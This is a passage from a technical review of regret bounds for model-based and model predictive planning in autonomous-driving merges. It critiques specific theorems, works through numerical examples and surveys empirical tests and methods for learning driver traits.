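The infimum covers every way of pairing draws $X$ from $p$ with draws $Y$ from $q$. When the driver's true path is fixed, $q$ is a single point and $W$ is the average distance from $X$ to that point. For a one-dimensional Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, $W$ is about 0.016.

Total variation, another common choice, ignores how far apart the states are. Suppose the model is certain that the driver will be 15 metres back and the driver is actually 15.1 metres back. The total variation distance is 1, its largest possible value, and it would still be 1 if the driver were 50 metres back. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 metres in the first case and 35 metres in the second. Asadi and colleagues make the same point with a model that adds or subtracts slightly the wrong number.

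The Wasserstein distance also fits neatly with steepness. If a function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, then

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[g]\,\right| \le K\, W(p,q)$$

If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, moving the probability mass by 0.1 metres on average cannot change the average of $g$ by more than $0.1K$. When $g$ is the value function, this inequality limits how much a prediction error can raise or lower the estimated value.

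### Swapping the model in one step at a time

The proof must still account for the planner's forecast differing from the real encounter at all $L$ steps at once. It does so by moving from one to the other through a series of mixed rollouts, where a rollout is one simulated run of a plan.

For a fixed merge plan and $L = 3$, rollout 0 uses the human model's actions at all three steps. Rollout 1 uses the real driver's action at the first step and the model's actions at the other two. Rollout 2 uses the real driver's actions at the first two steps, and rollout 3 uses them at all three. The difference between rollouts 0 and 3 is the sum of the differences between consecutive rollouts.

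Neighbouring rollouts differ in how the driver's action is chosen at only one step. Rollouts 1 and 2 are identical until the second step, where one uses the real driver and the other uses the model. Both use the model after that. The swap changes the distribution of the next state, and by the inequality above, the effect on everything that follows is at most $\gamma^2 K$ times a Wasserstein distance. The reward at the swapped step can also differ if it depends directly on the driver's action.

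Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a clean form of the result. For any fixed policy,

$$\left|\hat V_L - V_L\right| \;\le\; K \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[W_t\big]$$

Here $\hat V_L$ and $V_L$ are the policy's values over $L$ steps under the model and in reality, respectively, and both use the same value estimate for the final state. $W_t$ is the model's one-step error at step $t$, and $K$ is the steepest slope of the model's value estimates over all horizons. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to the state errors accumulated by each step, so later swaps add more to the bound.

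The inequality compares one policy under two models, whereas regret compares two policies. The planner can undervalue the best plan and overvalue the one it picks, and both errors can add to the regret. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) splits the loss into the error in valuing the chosen policy and the difference between the best values under the two models, and bounds each part with a Wasserstein distance. If each part is at most 2, the regret can be as large as 4.

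### The bound and the choice of horizon

Lemma 4.4 and Theorem 4.6 in the paper by Wang and colleagues carry the argument through to average regret. With all the swap costs collected in one term, the bound has the form

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V^*(x(t) \mid u_H) - V^{\hat\pi}(x(t) \mid u_H)\Big) \;\le\; \gamma^L\,\bar\epsilon_v \;+\; C_L(\mu,\sigma)$$

The average value error $\bar\epsilon_v$ is the learned value function's error averaged over the $T$ planning problems. Its weight $\gamma^L$ shrinks as the horizon grows, because a longer plan relies less on the value estimate at its end. The term $C_L(\mu,\sigma)$ accounts for the regret from mispredicting the driver. It grows with the horizon and the prediction errors, and depends on $\gamma$ and two constants, $R_{\max}$ for rewards and $V_{\max}$ for values.

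Suppose the driver's action is one-dimensional, $\gamma = 0.85$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 10$, $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 0.02$ and the average value error is 5. The bound is then:

| Horizon $L$ | Value error | Prediction error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 0.19 | 4.44 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 0.49 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 0.88 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 2.61 | 1.34 | 3.95 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 1.85 | 4.07 |

Looking three or four steps ahead gives the lowest bound. Going from four steps to five lowers the value error's contribution by 0.39 but raises the prediction error's by 0.51. The best horizon depends on how large the value error is relative to the prediction error. With an average value error of 2, a single step gives the lowest bound, 1.89. With a value error of 10, the bound is still falling at five steps, where it reaches 6.29.

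This middle optimum depends on how the proof counts errors. In the formula by Xiao and colleagues, with a steepness of 10 and a one-step error of 0.016, the prediction term is only 0.14 at one step and 0.50 at five. Adding the same value error gives totals of 4.39 and 2.72. Each additional step removes $0.15 \times 5\gamma^L$ of value error and adds about $0.14\gamma^L$ of prediction error, so the total keeps falling however far the planner looks. Under this formula, a middle horizon can be best only if the model's one-step errors are larger further into the future or its value estimates become steeper.

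Both may well happen on the road. A human model probably predicts the next half second better than the fourth second. The useful horizon then depends on how quickly the model's predictions get worse further ahead, which a single $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for all steps cannot represent.

### The default settings give an impossible number

The paper's default settings are $\mu = 1.8$, $\sigma = 1$, a value error of 10 and a planning horizon of five steps. With the other constants as above, the value-error part of the bound is 4.4 and the whole bound is about 476.

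With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.85$, the sum of discounted rewards is at most $1/(1-0.85) \approx 6.7$. Regret can't exceed this either, even if the planner earns nothing while the comparator earns the maximum at every step. The bound is about 70 times larger, so every planner satisfies it, including one that ignores the human model.

The bound in the small-error example is better, but it is also large mostly because the inputs are poor. A value error of 5 is three quarters of the possible range, and the lowest bound in the table still allows the ego vehicle to lose 59 per cent of the total reward it could earn. A useful guarantee would require a much better value function as well as accurate predictions.

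*Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a similar bound in reverse. It starts from a tolerable loss of value, derives the largest prediction error that would keep the loss tolerable, and calls the vehicle's information sufficient if it allows predictions that accurate. This seems a more promising use of such bounds, since a developer can check the required accuracy against data before relying on it. It still requires a trustworthy limit on steepness.

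### Bounded values can still be steep

The theorem presents $V_{\max}$ as a limit on the size of the value function, but the proof in the appendix uses it as a Lipschitz constant, which limits the function's steepness. A value function can be bounded and still be steep, for example when a small change in a car's position determines whether it collides.

Suppose that in the merge, a narrow miss has a value of 78 and a collision 24, and that the two differ by 10 centimetres in the driver's position. Value then changes by 54 over 0.1 metres, a slope of 540 per metre, although no value exceeds 100. If value drops suddenly at contact, no finite slope can bound the change. A collision penalty of ten million raises the slope over those 10 centimetres to about 100 million per metre.

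Uncertainty about later motion can make the drop more gradual. If the driver's final position varies around its mean with a standard deviation of half a metre, the expected value changes by at most about 43 per metre, because nearby states have similar chances of a collision. However, Wang and colleagues define regret with the driver's actual actions held fixed, so the comparator does not average over this variation.

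Smooth rewards would not settle the matter either. Asadi and colleagues show that the value function's steepness is at most

$$\frac{K_R}{1 - \gamma K}$$

where $K_R$ is the steepness of the reward and $K$ that of the dynamics, provided that $\gamma K < 1$. Even a simple description of two cars can fail this condition. If the state consists of the gap in metres and the relative speed in metres per second, one step of 0.1 second has $K \approx 1.05$, and $\gamma = 0.99$ allows at most 1.01. Giving speed ten times as much weight in the distance brings $K$ down to 1.005 and satisfies the condition, but then the value function may still be almost 200 times as steep as the reward.

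Where the condition fails, *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) proves a weaker property called Hölder continuity, in which a state difference $d$ changes the value by at most a constant times $d^\beta$, with $\beta = \ln(1/\gamma)/\ln K$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 1.05$, $\beta$ is about 0.2, so reducing the prediction error to a hundredth of its original size would reduce the bound on the loss only to about 40 per cent of its original value. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) uses this property to prove a Wasserstein bound that holds whenever the dynamics, rewards and policy are Lipschitz, even if the value function is not.

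*Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) makes the steepness assumption but calls it strong. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives an example in which rewards and dynamics are Lipschitz but the value function is not. It also shows that planning against the worst model within a small Wasserstein distance of the estimated one can restore a local limit on the value function's steepness. However, this changes the planner's goal and would make the ego vehicle more cautious.

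Asadi and colleagues generated 100,000 small random problems, each with an imperfect model, and compared two measures of the model's error, Wasserstein distance and total variation, with the resulting error in value. Wasserstein distance tracked the value error better when neighbouring states had similar rewards, but it had no advantage when rewards were random and neighbouring states could have very different values. This limitation matters for driving because two neighbouring states can have very different values when only one of them is a collision.

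### The alternative for bounded values

A proof that assumes only bounded values can use total variation, and Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove such a bound for a planner of the same design. With a perfect search for the best plan, it is

$$J^{*} - J^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^L}\left[\epsilon_m\left(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t t + \gamma^L L\, V_{\max}\right) + \gamma^L \epsilon_v\right]$$

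The best policy has return $J^*$, and the planner has return $J^{\hat\pi}$. The model's largest total variation error at any step is $\epsilon_m$, and the value function's largest error in any state is $\epsilon_v$. Here $V_{\max}$ bounds the magnitude of the value function.

The factor $2/(1-\gamma^L)$ in front has no counterpart in the theorem by Wang and colleagues. The 2 appears because the planner can misestimate the value of both the best plan and the one it chooses. Dividing by $1-\gamma^L$ accounts for the same errors recurring as the vehicle keeps planning. For $\gamma = 0.85$ and $L = 5$, the factor is 3.6. With a perfect human model and a value error of 5, the bound is 8, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 6.7. With $\epsilon_m = 0.02$, the bound rises to 10.

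In the merge, $\epsilon_m$ would be 1 rather than 0.02, which raises the bound to about 110. The driver takes a single path, while a Gaussian forecast spreads its probability over many, so the total variation distance between them is 1 however narrow the forecast is. Assuming only that values are bounded therefore makes the proof sound, but the bound no longer shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the driver's actual path.

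Wang and colleagues use the average value error rather than the largest, which makes their bound smaller. But a planner searches for plans that end in states with high estimated values, so it tends to find states where the estimate is too high. An average over ordinary traffic can miss those states.

### Gaps in the proof

With perfect predictions and a perfect value function, the planner would have no regret. The bound derived in the appendix does not fall to zero in that case, because some of its terms do not vanish with the errors. At the default settings, these terms alone exceed 6.7. The theorem omits them without explanation. It could still be true, but this proof does not establish it.

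The proof also compares the best attainable value with $U_0$, the value that the planner's own model assigns to the plan, whereas regret depends on the value the plan actually achieves. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the driver will yield, and so assigns a value of 90 to merging ahead. The ego vehicle merges ahead and receives 78, when joining behind would have given it the best attainable value, 84. Using the model's estimate gives a regret of 84 − 90 = −6, but the actual regret is 84 − 78 = 6. A complete proof must also bound the error in valuing the chosen plan, as Zhou and colleagues do.

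Wang and colleagues describe the bound as tight, which normally means that regret can come close to it in some problem. They give no lower bound to show this, and at the default settings no problem can have a regret of 476. Asadi and colleagues support the same claim for their compounding formula with an example in which the true system multiplies the state by $K$ and the model multiplies it by $K$ and adds $\Delta$. After $n$ steps, the two differ by exactly the amount given by the formula.

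$C_L$ is the term that does not shrink with more driving. Even if the value function improves with experience until $\bar\epsilon_v$ is close to zero, the bound in the five-step small-error example settles at 1.85. A developer could then lower it by shortening the horizon to one step, where the prediction part is only 0.19. The limit would be zero only if the human model also kept improving, and the theorem does not describe how that model learns.

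### Non-linear dynamics and fixed human actions

If the dynamics are linear, Gaussian errors stay Gaussian, so a mean and a variance are enough to describe the state error at any step. Steering makes the dynamics non-linear, because a car's sideways motion depends on the sine of its heading. For non-linear dynamics, Wang and colleagues assume that the state error follows a diffusion, a process that combines smooth drift with small Gaussian shocks. This makes the mathematics manageable, but they do not derive the form of the error from the vehicle's motion and the human model's mistakes.

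When the model misjudges a driver's intention, its errors accumulate in one direction instead of partly cancelling as independent errors would. If it expects the driver to brake at 1 m/s² and the driver accelerates at 1 m/s², the acceleration error is 2 m/s² at every step, and after 4 seconds the predicted position is off by 16 metres. If the acceleration errors were independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², a 16-metre position error would be about 11 standard deviations from the mean. Real prediction errors also often have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which matters most for collision probabilities.

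Another restriction is that the comparator holds the human's actions fixed. If the ego vehicle hesitates and the driver accelerates in response, the comparator is the best plan against an accelerating driver, even if a prompt merge would have made the driver yield. Joining behind may then have zero regret although a different plan would have earned more, a loss that only policy regret would measure.

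The bound also treats each forecast separately and doesn't account for the vehicle correcting it a tenth of a second later, although errors can shrink when the vehicle replans.

### A curve of the bound is not a driving result

Wang and colleagues report finding Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it, in their analysis of the ego vehicle's performance. A planner that looks further ahead optimises more thoroughly against its model's predictions, and past some point that could make real performance worse.

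It is plausible that a middle horizon is best, but the supporting curve plots the upper bound on regret, not regret measured in driving. The two need not be lowest at the same horizon. In the worked example above, two ways of counting the same prediction errors give different answers about whether a middle horizon is best at all. Finding the best horizon for a real planner would require running it at several horizons and comparing the results.

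Experiments outside driving show that how far ahead a planner looks should depend on its model's errors. Xiao and colleagues built a maze of four rooms with a model that was perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. A learning method diverged when it used the same horizon everywhere. When it used shorter horizons where the model was poor, it learned successfully and did better than a model-free method. Similarly, the ego vehicle could rely on long forecasts on an open motorway and shorter ones beside a hesitant driver, which is impossible with a single horizon chosen from an average $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

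Sikchi and colleagues likewise found that planning over a fixed horizon without a learned value at the end performed poorly in simulated robot tasks, because the planner did not account for rewards beyond the horizon. Their experiments support including both parts of the trade-off but do not test the size of either bound.

Total prediction error may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) built 48 models with controlled amounts of error in task-relevant and irrelevant features. Models with the same total error produced both the best and the worst planners. One model had a total error of 0.035, all of it in irrelevant features apart from unavoidable noise, and its planner succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes. Another model, with a total error of 0.059, had its additional error in relevant features, and the success rate fell to 85 per cent. Adding irrelevant error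 to this second model raised its total to 0.074 but left the success rate at 85 per cent.

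## Regret when the vehicle replans at every step

The bound by Wang and colleagues sums the effects of prediction errors over the whole plan, so its prediction term grows with the horizon. But an MPC planner carries out only the first tenth of a second of each plan before it observes the driver again. Lin and colleagues account for this replanning in their theory of dynamic regret. Under their conditions, an error in the forecast for a distant step barely changes the vehicle's current action.

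### The driver's motion as a disturbance

In the simplest version of the theory, the state changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B_t u_t + w_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the ego vehicle's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance, meaning any effect on the state that the planner does not choose. In the merge, the state can be the gap and relative speed, measured from their target values, and the disturbance is the effect of the driver's acceleration. The planner minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, and $T$ is now the number of steps in one complete run.

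At each step $t$, the human model forecasts the disturbances for the next $k$ steps. The size of the forecast error $\tau$ steps ahead is $\rho_{t,\tau}$, and $P(\tau)$ is the sum of $\rho_{t,\tau}^2$ over the run. The disturbances must be bounded, but the errors need not be Gaussian or independent, so the theory also covers a model that incorrectly predicts a driver's intention.

### From a wrong forecast to regret

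The derivation starts with a single planning problem. Change the forecast for each step $\tau$ by an amount $\delta_\tau$, solve the problem again and compare the first actions of the two plans. A perturbation bound limits the difference:

$$\lVert u_t - u_t' \rVert \le H \sum_{\tau} \lambda^{\tau}\, \delta_\tau$$

The constant $H$ is at least 1, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.7$, an error ten steps ahead has 3 per cent of the weight of an error in the current step.

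The value of $\lambda$ depends on the vehicle and the cost function. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to the squares of the gap error in metres, the relative speed in m/s and the vehicle's acceleration in m/s². It then corrects mistakes gently, and $\lambda$ is about 0.917 per tenth of a second.

| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Weight if λ = 0.7 | Weight if λ = 0.917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.70 | 0.92 |
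| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1 s | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 4 s | 0.0000006 | 0.03 |

For the gentle planner, forecasts more than a second ahead still carry about 40 per cent of the total weight.

The next stage bounds the per-step error $e_t$, the gap between the ego vehicle's action and the one it would take if it knew the future. The ideal path passes through some particular state $k$ steps from now. With exact forecasts and that state as its target, the ego vehicle would choose the same first action, because every section of an optimal path is itself optimal. Its action can therefore differ only because the forecasts are wrong or because it aims for the wrong end state:

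$$e_t \le H \sum_{\tau=0}^{k-1} \lambda^{\tau} \rho_{t,\tau} + H \lambda^{k} d_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between the plan's end state and the one on the ideal path. Suppose the human model mistakes an accelerating driver for a braking one and is off by 2 m/s² at every step. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $H = 1$, the weighted sum is about 6.7. If the model is wrong only after the first second, the sum is 0.19.

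A wrong action also leaves the vehicle in a slightly wrong state for the next step. This offset fades too, because the best plans from two nearby states converge. If the action is off by $e$ at every step, then however long the run, the distance from the optimal trajectory OPT never exceeds $L_g H e/(1-\lambda)$, where $L_g$ is how far one unit of action can move the next state.

Adding up the squared per-step errors gives Theorem 4.1:

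$$\text{cost(MPC)} - \text{cost(OPT)} \le O\!\left(\sqrt{T S + \lambda^{2k} T^2} + S\right), \qquad S = \sum_{\tau=0}^{k-1} \lambda^{\tau} P(\tau)$$

$S$ is the total squared prediction error, with errors $\tau$ steps ahead weighted by $\lambda^\tau$. The term $\lambda^{2k}T^2$ arises because the vehicle looks only $k$ steps ahead. The $O$ omits constants that do not depend on $T$. With perfect forecasts, $S$ is zero and the bound is proportional to $\lambda^k T$.

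If the human model's typical error never shrinks, $P(\tau)$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound. For the bound to be sublinear, the forecasts must improve during the run and the horizon must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of $T$. If the total squared error grew like $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the bound would grow like $T^{3/4}$.

### Why distant errors fade

Errors still compound in the forecast. The driver's predicted position 4 seconds ahead may be 16 metres off even when the ego vehicle's first action is nearly right. The vehicle will have replanned many times with newer observations before that error would matter. Replanning helps only if the vehicle can still undo the effects of its earlier actions, and the theorem needs two further conditions to ensure this.

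The system must be controllable, meaning that bounded actions can steer it to any target state within a fixed number of steps. In the merge, two steps are enough in theory. To open the gap by one metre and return to the original relative speed in those 0.2 seconds, the ego vehicle would have to accelerate at 100 m/s² and then brake just as hard. The linear theorem allows this because it puts no limits on actions. A car limited to 3 m/s² needs about 1.2 seconds for the same manoeuvre.

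The costs must also be strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. The vehicle then has a single best plan, and a small change in the forecast changes that plan only slightly. *Controllability and Observability Imply Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Dynamic Optimization* (2021) names two related conditions in its title. Observability here roughly means that any departure from the intended state eventually affects the cost.

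Engineers already use this decay. In *Multi-Timescale Model Predictive Control for Slow-Fast Systems*, Schroth, Morton and colleagues (2025) use a detailed model for the first part of the horizon and a cruder one with longer steps for the rest. This made planning up to 16 times faster on three simulated robots without making control noticeably worse. However, they warn that a planner checks its constraints only at the steps, so if the steps are too long, a planned path can pass through an obstacle.

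Theorem 4.1 also requires each plan to end exactly at the target state and sets a minimum horizon:

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(4H^3 L_g/(1-\lambda)^2\big)}{\ln(1/\lambda)}$$

For the gentle planner, $L_g$ is about 0.1. Even with $H = 1$, the smallest value allowed, the horizon must be at least 47 steps, so the theorem does not cover the 40-step merge. The planner may still perform well, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With $\lambda = 0.7$, five steps would be enough.

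### Merging ahead or behind is not a convex choice

Merging ahead of the human driver and joining behind can both be good plans, but their average puts the ego vehicle alongside the driver, so the cost of the merge is not convex. *Resilient Branching MPC for Multi-Vehicle Traffic Scenarios Using Adversarial Disturbance Sequences* (2021) makes this point about motorway merging and adds that other drivers can depart from their predicted behaviour by as much as the vehicle's own control limits, so the prediction errors may not be small either.

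Suppose the planner merges ahead if the predicted gap after 4 seconds is at least 15 metres, and otherwise brakes at 2 m/s² to join behind. Suppose also that the gap will be exactly 15 metres if the other driver holds 20 m/s. An error of 1 m/s² in the last of the 40 prediction steps moves the driver's predicted position by only half a centimetre, but that can change the ego vehicle's first action by 2 m/s². With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $H = 1$, the perturbation bound would limit this change to about a millionth of that size.

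This breaks the proof, but the regret may still be small. Near the threshold, the two manoeuvres have almost the same expected value. With the values from the start of the merge example, if the driver's true chance of yielding is 49 per cent and the model estimates 51 per cent, merging ahead loses 0.12 units on average. Against a comparator chosen with knowledge of what the driver will do, a wrong choice still adds 6 units of regret.

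Repeated changes of plan do more harm. An ego vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then decides to merge ahead is a metre further back and 2 m/s slower than if it had held its speed. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) warns that frequent switching between ways of passing an obstacle can lead to collisions, even if the robot always picks the plan with the lowest cost. It proposes giving precedence to the previous choice. Replanning makes errors fade in the theorem, but near a threshold it also allows the vehicle to switch plans up to ten times a second.

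Another remedy is to delay the choice. The planner in *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) keeps separate branches for different predictions. In a simulated motorway merge, the vehicle does not commit at first to going in front of or behind the other car, and the branches converge as the uncertainty falls. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a ramp merge in which one controller briefly accelerates after 0.6 seconds to test how the other driver responds, then merges in front. The controllers that do not seek information merge behind because they remain uncertain about the driver.

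Once the vehicle has chosen a manoeuvre, the remaining task is closer to the one in the theorem. Keeping a chosen gap behind a particular car has a single best solution, and small forecast errors require only small corrections. The regret bound is therefore more credible for carrying out a merge than for deciding which merge to attempt.

### Non-linear dynamics and control limits

Lin and colleagues also prove a version for non-linear dynamics and constraints, which is closer to a real car. Theorem 5.1 has the same form as the linear result, but it holds only near the optimal trajectory. The prediction errors must be small enough to keep the vehicle there, and each plan must end close to where OPT will be at that time. A planner generally cannot check this, because OPT depends on the future. If OPT merges ahead of the driver and the planner aims for a place behind, the plan may end tens of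 metres from OPT.

The guaranteed decay can also be very slow. The formula for $\lambda$ depends on the largest and smallest singular values of a matrix that describes the planning problem near its optimum. If these differ by a factor of ten, $\lambda$ is 0.9975, and an error 40 steps ahead keeps 90 per cent of its weight. The error's true influence may fade much faster.

In some problems, the effect of the required end point on the first action does not fade as the end gets further away. Lin and colleagues give an example in which the state is one number, each action changes it by at most 0.8 in either direction, and the cost pulls it alternately towards 0.8 and −0.8. After the first step, the controller always moves at its limit, swinging between 0.4 and −0.4. A small enough shift in the required end point shifts the whole path by the same amount, including the first action, however far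 away the end is. The effect does fade if the actions are limited in only one direction and the cost is suitably convex. Cars have limits on both acceleration and braking, and a planner is most likely to stay at those limits in an emergency.

The regret bound in Theorem 5.1 limits the cost but does not guarantee that some plan satisfies all the constraints at every step (feasibility). If the driver accelerates until no available manoeuvre keeps the minimum distance, the planner has no valid solution. A developer has to secure feasibility by other means.

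### A 2025 test of the bounds

*Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (Nguyen, 2025) tested the linear results on a simulated system with two state variables and steps of 0.1 second. The controller followed a moving target under random disturbances. Nguyen added uniform noise of strength up to 1.0 to the forecasts, varied the horizon from 10 to 100 steps, and compared the cost with that of a controller given all information in advance.

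With perfect forecasts, the per-step error fell exponentially as the horizon grew, as the theory predicts. When only the disturbance forecasts were wrong, the error generally fell and then levelled off. When the dynamics and costs were wrong too, the controller diverged at noise strengths of about 0.2 or more. Lin and colleagues' theorem for this case likewise requires small errors, since a controller with a bad enough model of its own vehicle cannot keep the vehicle stable.

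Nguyen reports sublinear regret at every noise level when only the disturbance forecasts were wrong. The runs lasted at most 200 steps, or 20 seconds, too short to establish how regret grows in the long run. Constant noise usually adds about the same cost at every step, which makes the bound in Theorem 4.1 grow in proportion to $T$. The study also measured regret for particular starting states and disturbances, whereas the theorem covers the worst case.

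Longer horizons did not always help. At the highest noise level, regret in the disturbance-only tests was lowest with a horizon of 20 steps. Nguyen found a similar pattern with a neural network that supplied all the forecasts, including those of the dynamics and costs:

| Training steps | Regret, horizon 10 | Regret, horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 727 | 260 billion |
| 50 | 26.9 | 35.4 |
| 500 | 52.6 | 11.0 |
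| 50,000 | 35.9 | 0.075 |

A long planning horizon was very harmful with an untrained network, slightly harmful with a poor one and very useful with a good one. But Nguyen trained the network on the true values for every time step of the same problem, so it only had to memorise a fixed sequence, whereas a model of human drivers has to predict people who were not in its training data. The study also left out non-linear systems, and its controller never had to choose between two ways round an obstacle.

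### Tracking unknown motion in 2026

Navsalkar, Zhou and Tzoumas (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics*, consider a robot that must follow a target without knowing how the target moves. Their method trains several predictors from scratch during the run. It scores each on recent accuracy, picks one at random, favoring those that have scored well, and passes its forecast to a model predictive controller that looks one second ahead.

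They prove that expected regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$. The bound on average regret therefore falls like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes a run 16 times as long. Regret is measured against the same controller given the target's true dynamics, so it excludes any loss caused by the short horizon. The proof assumes a perturbation bound like the one used by Lin and colleagues, a value function of limited steepness, and at least one predictor that can represent the target's motion exactly.

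If no predictor can do that, the bound on average regret settles at a level proportional to the remaining error. If the best predictor changes $\kappa$ times, the main term becomes $\kappa^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. If it changes at a constant rate, this term grows in proportion to $T$ and the no-regret guarantee fails. The proof also replaces the decaying weights with constants, so an error at the end of the horizon counts as much as one in the next step.

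Navsalkar and colleagues tested the method on small Crazyflie drones, in simulation and on hardware, against three other methods that learn during the run. In simulation, its tracking error was about half that of the best version of one of them when the target followed a wave, and less than half when the target moved at random. Average regret fell over time when the target flew a figure of eight, a wave or a smooth looping curve, but rose when the target moved at random or switched between kinds of motion.

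A driver who first makes room and then accelerates is a switching target. The drone's task is also easier in one respect, because the cost of being far from a target is convex, whereas a car avoiding another can pass on either side, which makes its problem nonconvex. The predictors use only the target's past motion, so they cannot represent a driver who responds to the ego vehicle.

Learning from scratch also takes time. In one figure-eight simulation, the predictors that adapt quickly did better for about the first 40 seconds, and the slower but more accurate ones did better after that. A merge lasts 4 seconds, so an ego vehicle has to start with a general model of drivers and use the encounter to learn only what is particular to the driver behind it.

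## Learning a driver's characteristics during the encounter

At the start of a merge, an ego vehicle has only a general model of how drivers behave. Over the next few seconds, it collects observations of the particular driver behind it. The planner can use these to rule out types of driver that do not fit and plan safely for the rest, or it can choose actions that reveal more about the driver.

### The value of knowing the driver

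In the running example, if the driver is equally likely to yield or accelerate, merging ahead is worth 84 on average, the same as merging behind. If the ego vehicle could identify the driver's type, it would merge ahead of drivers who yield and behind those who accelerate. This would raise the average to 87, so identifying the type is worth 3 units per merge.

In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) used simulation to measure how much a planner gains from knowing other drivers' traits. Their car had to move from the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway to the leftmost, among drivers who differed in eight hidden traits such as desired speed, following distance and politeness. One planner knew every driver's traits, and another assumed that every driver was "normal". When both had a rate of one hard braking manoeuvre every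 two trips, the planner that knew the traits finished 9.0 seconds sooner, in half the time the other took.

Inferring the traits closed more of this gap when the traits were correlated. When they were independent, a planner that considered the range of possible drivers closed about half the gap, while one that planned for only the most likely driver did little better than one that assumed every driver was normal. The simulated drivers spent most of their time near their desired speed, which made that speed easy to estimate but their reactions to the car hard to predict. When a single level of aggressiveness determined all eight traits, both inferring planners closed the gap completely. With a correlation of 0.75 between traits, inference still closed most of it. Sunberg and colleagues ruled out crashes by construction, so their results cover only efficiency and hard braking.

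### A confidence region for a driver's habits

Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, developed a method that learns about drivers and plans for the worst driver consistent with the data. It models a driver's acceleration as a weighted sum of known features:

$$a = \theta_1 (v_0 - v) \;-\; \theta_2 \max(v - v_f,\, 0) \;-\; \theta_3 \max(d_0 + vT_g - g,\, 0)$$

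Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the speed limit, $v_f$ the speed of the car in front and $g$ the gap to it. The driver's preferred gap is $d_0 + vT_g$. The planner is given the features but not the weights $\theta$, which describe how strongly the driver responds to each feature. Two more weights describe steering.

Because the model is linear in the weights, the ego vehicle can estimate them by least squares from noisy measurements of acceleration. After $N$ observations, the estimate $\hat\theta_N$ comes with a confidence region:

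$$\lVert \hat\theta_N - \theta \rVert_{G_N} \le \beta_N(\delta), \qquad \beta_N(\delta) = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(G_N)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\lambda^{d/2}}} + \sqrt{\lambda d}\;S$$

The matrix $G_N$ adds up the information each observation gives about the weights, so the region is narrow in directions that the data cover well. Each of the $d$ weights lies between $-S$ and $S$. The small penalty $\lambda$ keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. If the noise is independent and its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, the region contains the true weights at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$.

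Suppose that only $\theta_3$ is unknown, that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and that the driver wants a gap of 25 metres but has 15. A driver with $\theta_3 = 0.1$ then brakes at 1 m/s². Suppose also that the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², $\delta$ is 0.05, $\lambda$ is 1 and the estimate happens to be exactly right. If the driver's acceleration stays constant, the region gives these limits on the gap 4 seconds ahead:

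| Observations | Uncertainty in $\theta_3$ | Uncertainty in acceleration | Gap 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.2 | ±2 m/s² | −1 to 31 m |
| 5 | ±0.087 | ±0.87 m/s² | 16 to 30 m |
| 40 | ±0.033 | ±0.33 m/s² | 20 to 26 m |

The planner cannot exclude a collision before it has any observations, but it can after half a second. Lowering $\delta$ from one in 20 to one in a billion widens the region after five observations only to ±0.16, because its width depends on $\delta$ through a logarithm. However, the guarantee at that level requires the noise to behave like a Gaussian even in one-in-a-billion events.

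The driver in this model reacts only to the car in front, so the ego vehicle learns nothing about $\theta_3$ until it starts to move over, unless the driver is already too close to another car.

### Planning for every consistent future

An interval predictor turns the confidence region into a prediction of where the other car could go. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each position and speed, and the true path stays between them for every set of weights in the region and every disturbance within known bounds. The limits also depend on the ego vehicle's plan.

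A simple interval predictor can produce an interval that grows without end even though the true range shrinks. Suppose a quantity decays towards zero at an unknown rate between 1 and 2. If the predictor computes each limit from the worst value of the other, the two limits push each other apart. Leurent and colleagues instead start from the estimated dynamics and add only the spread around them, which keeps the interval stable in this example.

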